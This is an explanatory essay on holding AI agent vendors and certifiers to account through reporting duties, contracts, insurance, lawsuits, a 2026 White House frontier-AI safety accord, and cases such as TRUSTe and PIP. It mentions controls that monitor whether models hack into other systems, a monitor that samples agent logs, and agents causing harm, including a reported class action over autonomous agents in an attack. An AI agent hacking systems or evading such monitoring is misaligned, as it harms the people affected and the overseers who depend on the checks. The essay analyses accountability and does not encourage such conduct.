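Even the shoe shop may prefer not to complain, because its customers would learn from a public suspension that thieves had fooled its agent, and changing vendors might cost more than the theft. A vendor that offers a quick fix and a $20,000 credit could probably persuade the shop to keep quiet. The certifier and the vendor's other customers would then never hear of the flaw. It would be more reliable to require vendors to report serious failures whether or not anyone complains. ISO/IEC 17065 imposes a narrower duty to report changes that could affect whether vendors still meet the requirements.

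### Contracts, insurance and lawsuits

Suspension costs the vendor money mainly if other people have agreed to act on it. The shop's contract might require the vendor to report a suspension within 24 hours and let the shop cancel if the suspension lasts more than two weeks. Without such a clause, the shop could still owe the rest of a year's subscription. An insurer can also make a valid certificate a condition of cover, though ending the cover on the day of suspension could leave anyone the agent harmed the next day without compensation. Raising the premium instead would put pressure on the vendor while keeping the cover in place.

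In a lawsuit, the vendor can cite the certificate as evidence of reasonable care, while the shop can search the assessment for warnings the vendor ignored. US federal courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a later repair to prove earlier negligence, so the vendor can fix the agent without weakening its case. But many courts apply that rule only to the defendant's own repairs, so the jury might still hear that an outside certifier suspended the agent, which gives vendors another reason to fight a suspension.

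### The White House accord

A certificate holder has signed a contract with its certifier. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is much less binding. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. It concerns the companies' frontier models and involves no certificates, but it is the best current test of whether companies will submit to outside checks when there is no penalty for refusing.

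The two-page accord commits each company to four layers of control, according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The company first needs internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into other systems. An internal team then checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator does its own assessment, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved.

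Both the internal team and the auditor judge whether the controls are "operating as intended". The accord doesn't set a level of safety, so a company could plan weak controls and still pass. An auditor might confirm that a monitor reads 5% of an agent's logs, as the company planned, without having to judge whether 5% is enough.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed.

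| Deadline | Commitment | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can stop a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, and when the audit must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | How much detail to publish |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | How strict the standards must be |
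| 31 January 2027 | Aim for the board's independent committee to meet and check compliance | What happens if the committee doesn't meet |

Somewhat oddly, each company is due to hire its auditor a month before it needs any standards for the auditor to check. The board committee may also meet before the auditor has found anything, since its meeting has the same deadline as the standards. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes White House wording that the companies will only "aim" to hold that meeting, so a company that misses the date won't clearly have broken its promise.

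The accord is even less specific about the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls, agree on a narrow scope and publish a favourable report. Desai would require minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties and outside review of the auditors' work. Desai runs the audit firm Schellman, which would probably benefit from such rules, and the auditor who wrote the commentary for Federal News Network has a similar interest in asking for them. They are still right that the accord lacks these rules, and none of the dates agreed in December is a deadline for adding them.

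### Is a voluntary accord a good start?

The best argument for the accord is speed. The companies are due to have auditors three months after signing, while the first compulsory audits in Illinois don't begin until 2028 and Congress hasn't passed a federal law. Lawmakers could also learn from early audits which requirements work. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and acknowledged in the accord that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called it "a start". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, also considers the accord a positive step in many ways, but thinks it leaves questions unanswered.

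Publicity might partly substitute for a penalty. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports a September poll in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. A company that had no auditor by January while its five rivals did would face questions about why.

Critics can point to the voluntary safety commitments that the Biden White House obtained from leading AI companies in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping them. The companies averaged a little over half the available points, and 11 scored zero on protecting their models from theft. Some may have done more than they disclosed, particularly on security, but outsiders can't give them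 credit for undisclosed work. The new accord doesn't require the companies to publish their auditors' reports either.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no one has announced a way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump has said he is considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, but he has not said who would sit on it. The White House also has political reasons to avoid embarrassing the signatories. OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who signed the accord, and his wife gave $25 million to a Trump-aligned political committee in 2025.

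The biggest worry is that the accord may replace a law instead of leading to one. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. If the accord delays legislation by two years, its audits would have to be good to justify the wait. Without revealing trade secrets, the companies could make the audits' quality easier to judge by naming their auditors, publishing the scope of each assessment, and disclosing any other business they do with the auditor.

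### TRUSTe and the missing reviews

Companies that break the accord may face no penalty, but a regulator can take action against a certifier that breaks a promise to the public. TRUSTe told the public that it rechecked every company with its privacy seal each year. In November 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of these reviews between 2006 and early 2013. TRUSTe said these were fewer than 10% of the reviews due.

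The FTC treated the claim about yearly reviews as deceptive advertising, so it didn't need a special law on certifiers. The same approach could work against a certifier of AI agents that promised quarterly tests and skipped them, or an AI company that falsely announced it had hired an independent auditor. It works best on precise promises, because a certifier that promises to recheck agents "as appropriate" would be much harder to catch.

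TRUSTe's $200,000 payment came to less than $200 for each missed review, which may well have been cheaper than doing them. The settlement also barred it from misrepresenting its certification process, with the threat of civil penalties if it did so again, and required extra reporting on its children's privacy programme. Even so, in 2017 TRUSTe paid New York $100,000 to settle claims that it had failed to check children's websites properly for tracking software.

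The missed reviews went on for about seven years, partly because the people who knew about them had little reason to complain. When TRUSTe skipped a review, the website's owner kept the seal and avoided some work. If TRUSTe had been required to display the date of the last review beside each seal, any visitor could have spotted the problem.

An accreditation body can act sooner because it inspects certifiers regularly. UKAS's *Sanctions* explains that the British accreditor can suspend a certifier that doesn't meet its requirements, usually for up to three months and in exceptional cases for nine. Suspending a large certifier may leave hundreds of its clients unsure whether their certificates still count, so an accreditor could be reluctant to do it. It could instead stop the certifier from taking new clients while other certifiers recheck the existing ones.

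### What a certifier owes to victims

Victims can also sue the certifier, especially if the company it certified has no money. The breast-implant maker PIP collapsed in 2010 after French inspectors discovered its fraud, and women who had received its implants sued TÜV Rheinland, the notified body that had certified PIP's quality system.

One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, sought €40,000 in Germany. In February 2017 the EU's highest court, ruling on the questions of European law in her case, held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the implants or examine the company's business records. But if there was evidence that the devices might not meet the requirements, the notified body had to take all necessary steps to fulfil its obligations. The court also held that the certification rules existed to protect patients, but that national law determined when a careless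 certifier must compensate them.

German and French courts then reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because nobody had established that TÜV Rheinland had overlooked warning signs. In a different PIP case in 2020, it accepted that a notified body can in principle be liable to patients. In France, the highest court overturned a ruling in TÜV Rheinland's favour, noting that PIP had bought too little approved silicone gel for the number of implants it was selling. The Paris Court of Appeal then found in May 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

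For an AI certifier, complaints could be the warning signs. If three shops report that forged receipts fool the refund agent, a certifier that does nothing will struggle to argue that it had no reason to investigate. A rule based on warning signs therefore encourages certifiers to respond to complaints, but it could also encourage them to avoid receiving any. Requiring certifiers to read vendors' complaint records would remove that incentive.

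In the United States, a certifier's liability may depend on what its seal led people to believe. Zayda Hanberry, for example, slipped in new shoes that carried the Good Housekeeping seal. In 1969 a California appeals court let her sue the magazine's publisher for negligently endorsing the shoes, although the publisher hadn't made or sold them.

The right to sue is worth little if the certifier can't pay either. ISO/IEC 17065 requires "adequate" insurance or reserves but gives no figure. A small certifier with $1 million of cover could pay for many wrongful refunds, but not for $20 million of damage done by an agent to couriers' computers. A scheme owner or a state could set the minimum cover according to the harm an agent could do.

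### Should a certificate protect a company in court?

Some supporters of certification want to reduce the legal risk that certified companies face. Without such a benefit, a vendor has little reason to volunteer for a strict assessment that its customers haven't asked for. An assessment can even increase the vendor's legal risk, since a plaintiff's lawyer could use a written list of known faults as evidence.

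The risk is also hard to predict. Duball reports that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack, and the plaintiffs argue that the company can't excuse itself by saying its agents acted autonomously. Companies might do a good deal to reduce this uncertainty, and a state could use that to get them to fix their agents.

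Opponents want liability to stay strong because it makes companies take precautions that no checklist covers. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, argues that reducing the harm from AI requires "robust legal liability", along with regulation and an end to the race between developers. If passing a test protected a vendor from liability, the vendor would have less reason to fix a fault the test missed. Victims such as the couriers also had no say in the vendor's choice of certifier.

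A hypothetical example illustrates the dispute. Suppose 100 vendors each have a 4% chance a year of causing $1 million of damage, and victims normally recover 60% of their losses. If certification brings no legal protection, 20 vendors get certified. If it does, 60 get certified, but their victims recover only 30%.

| How much certification reduces the risk | Legal protection | Expected damage a year | Losses victims don't recover |
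|---|---|---|---|
| By half, to 2% | No | $3.6 million | $1.44 million |
| By half, to 2% | Yes | $2.8 million | $1.48 million |
| By a quarter, to 3% | No | $3.8 million | $1.52 million |
| By a quarter, to 3% | Yes | $3.4 million | $1.90 million |

Legal protection reduces total damage in both cases, but victims as a group end up slightly worse off if certification halves the risk and much worse off if it cuts the risk by only a quarter. Milder protection could benefit everyone. If victims of certified vendors recovered 50% of their losses and certification halved the risk, unrecovered losses would fall to $1.24 million. This assumes that milder protection would still attract 60 vendors, which is uncertain.

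US law already gives some approved products very strong protection from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient was injured when a heart catheter burst during surgery. The Supreme Court held that most claims under state law couldn't proceed because the catheter had passed the federal government's strictest review for medical devices. Copying that rule for AI agents would be hard to defend, since tests of agents are much newer and a private certifier may depend on the vendor for its income. California and Connecticut chose a far weaker benefit, letting an assessment serve as evidence without deciding the case.

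Another model comes from a 2002 US law on anti-terrorism technology. If the Department of Homeland Security approves a product, the seller's liability after a terrorist attack can't exceed the insurance the department requires it to carry. Victims can at least expect an insurer to pay, although a $5 million limit would leave the couriers to bear $15 million of their $20 million loss.

If a state does give certified vendors some protection, that protection should depend on how they behave after certification. A vendor that hid complaints or kept a suspended refund tool running should lose it. The couriers should also get the full assessment file, including the tests the agent failed, because without it they would have little chance of showing that the vendor had been careless.
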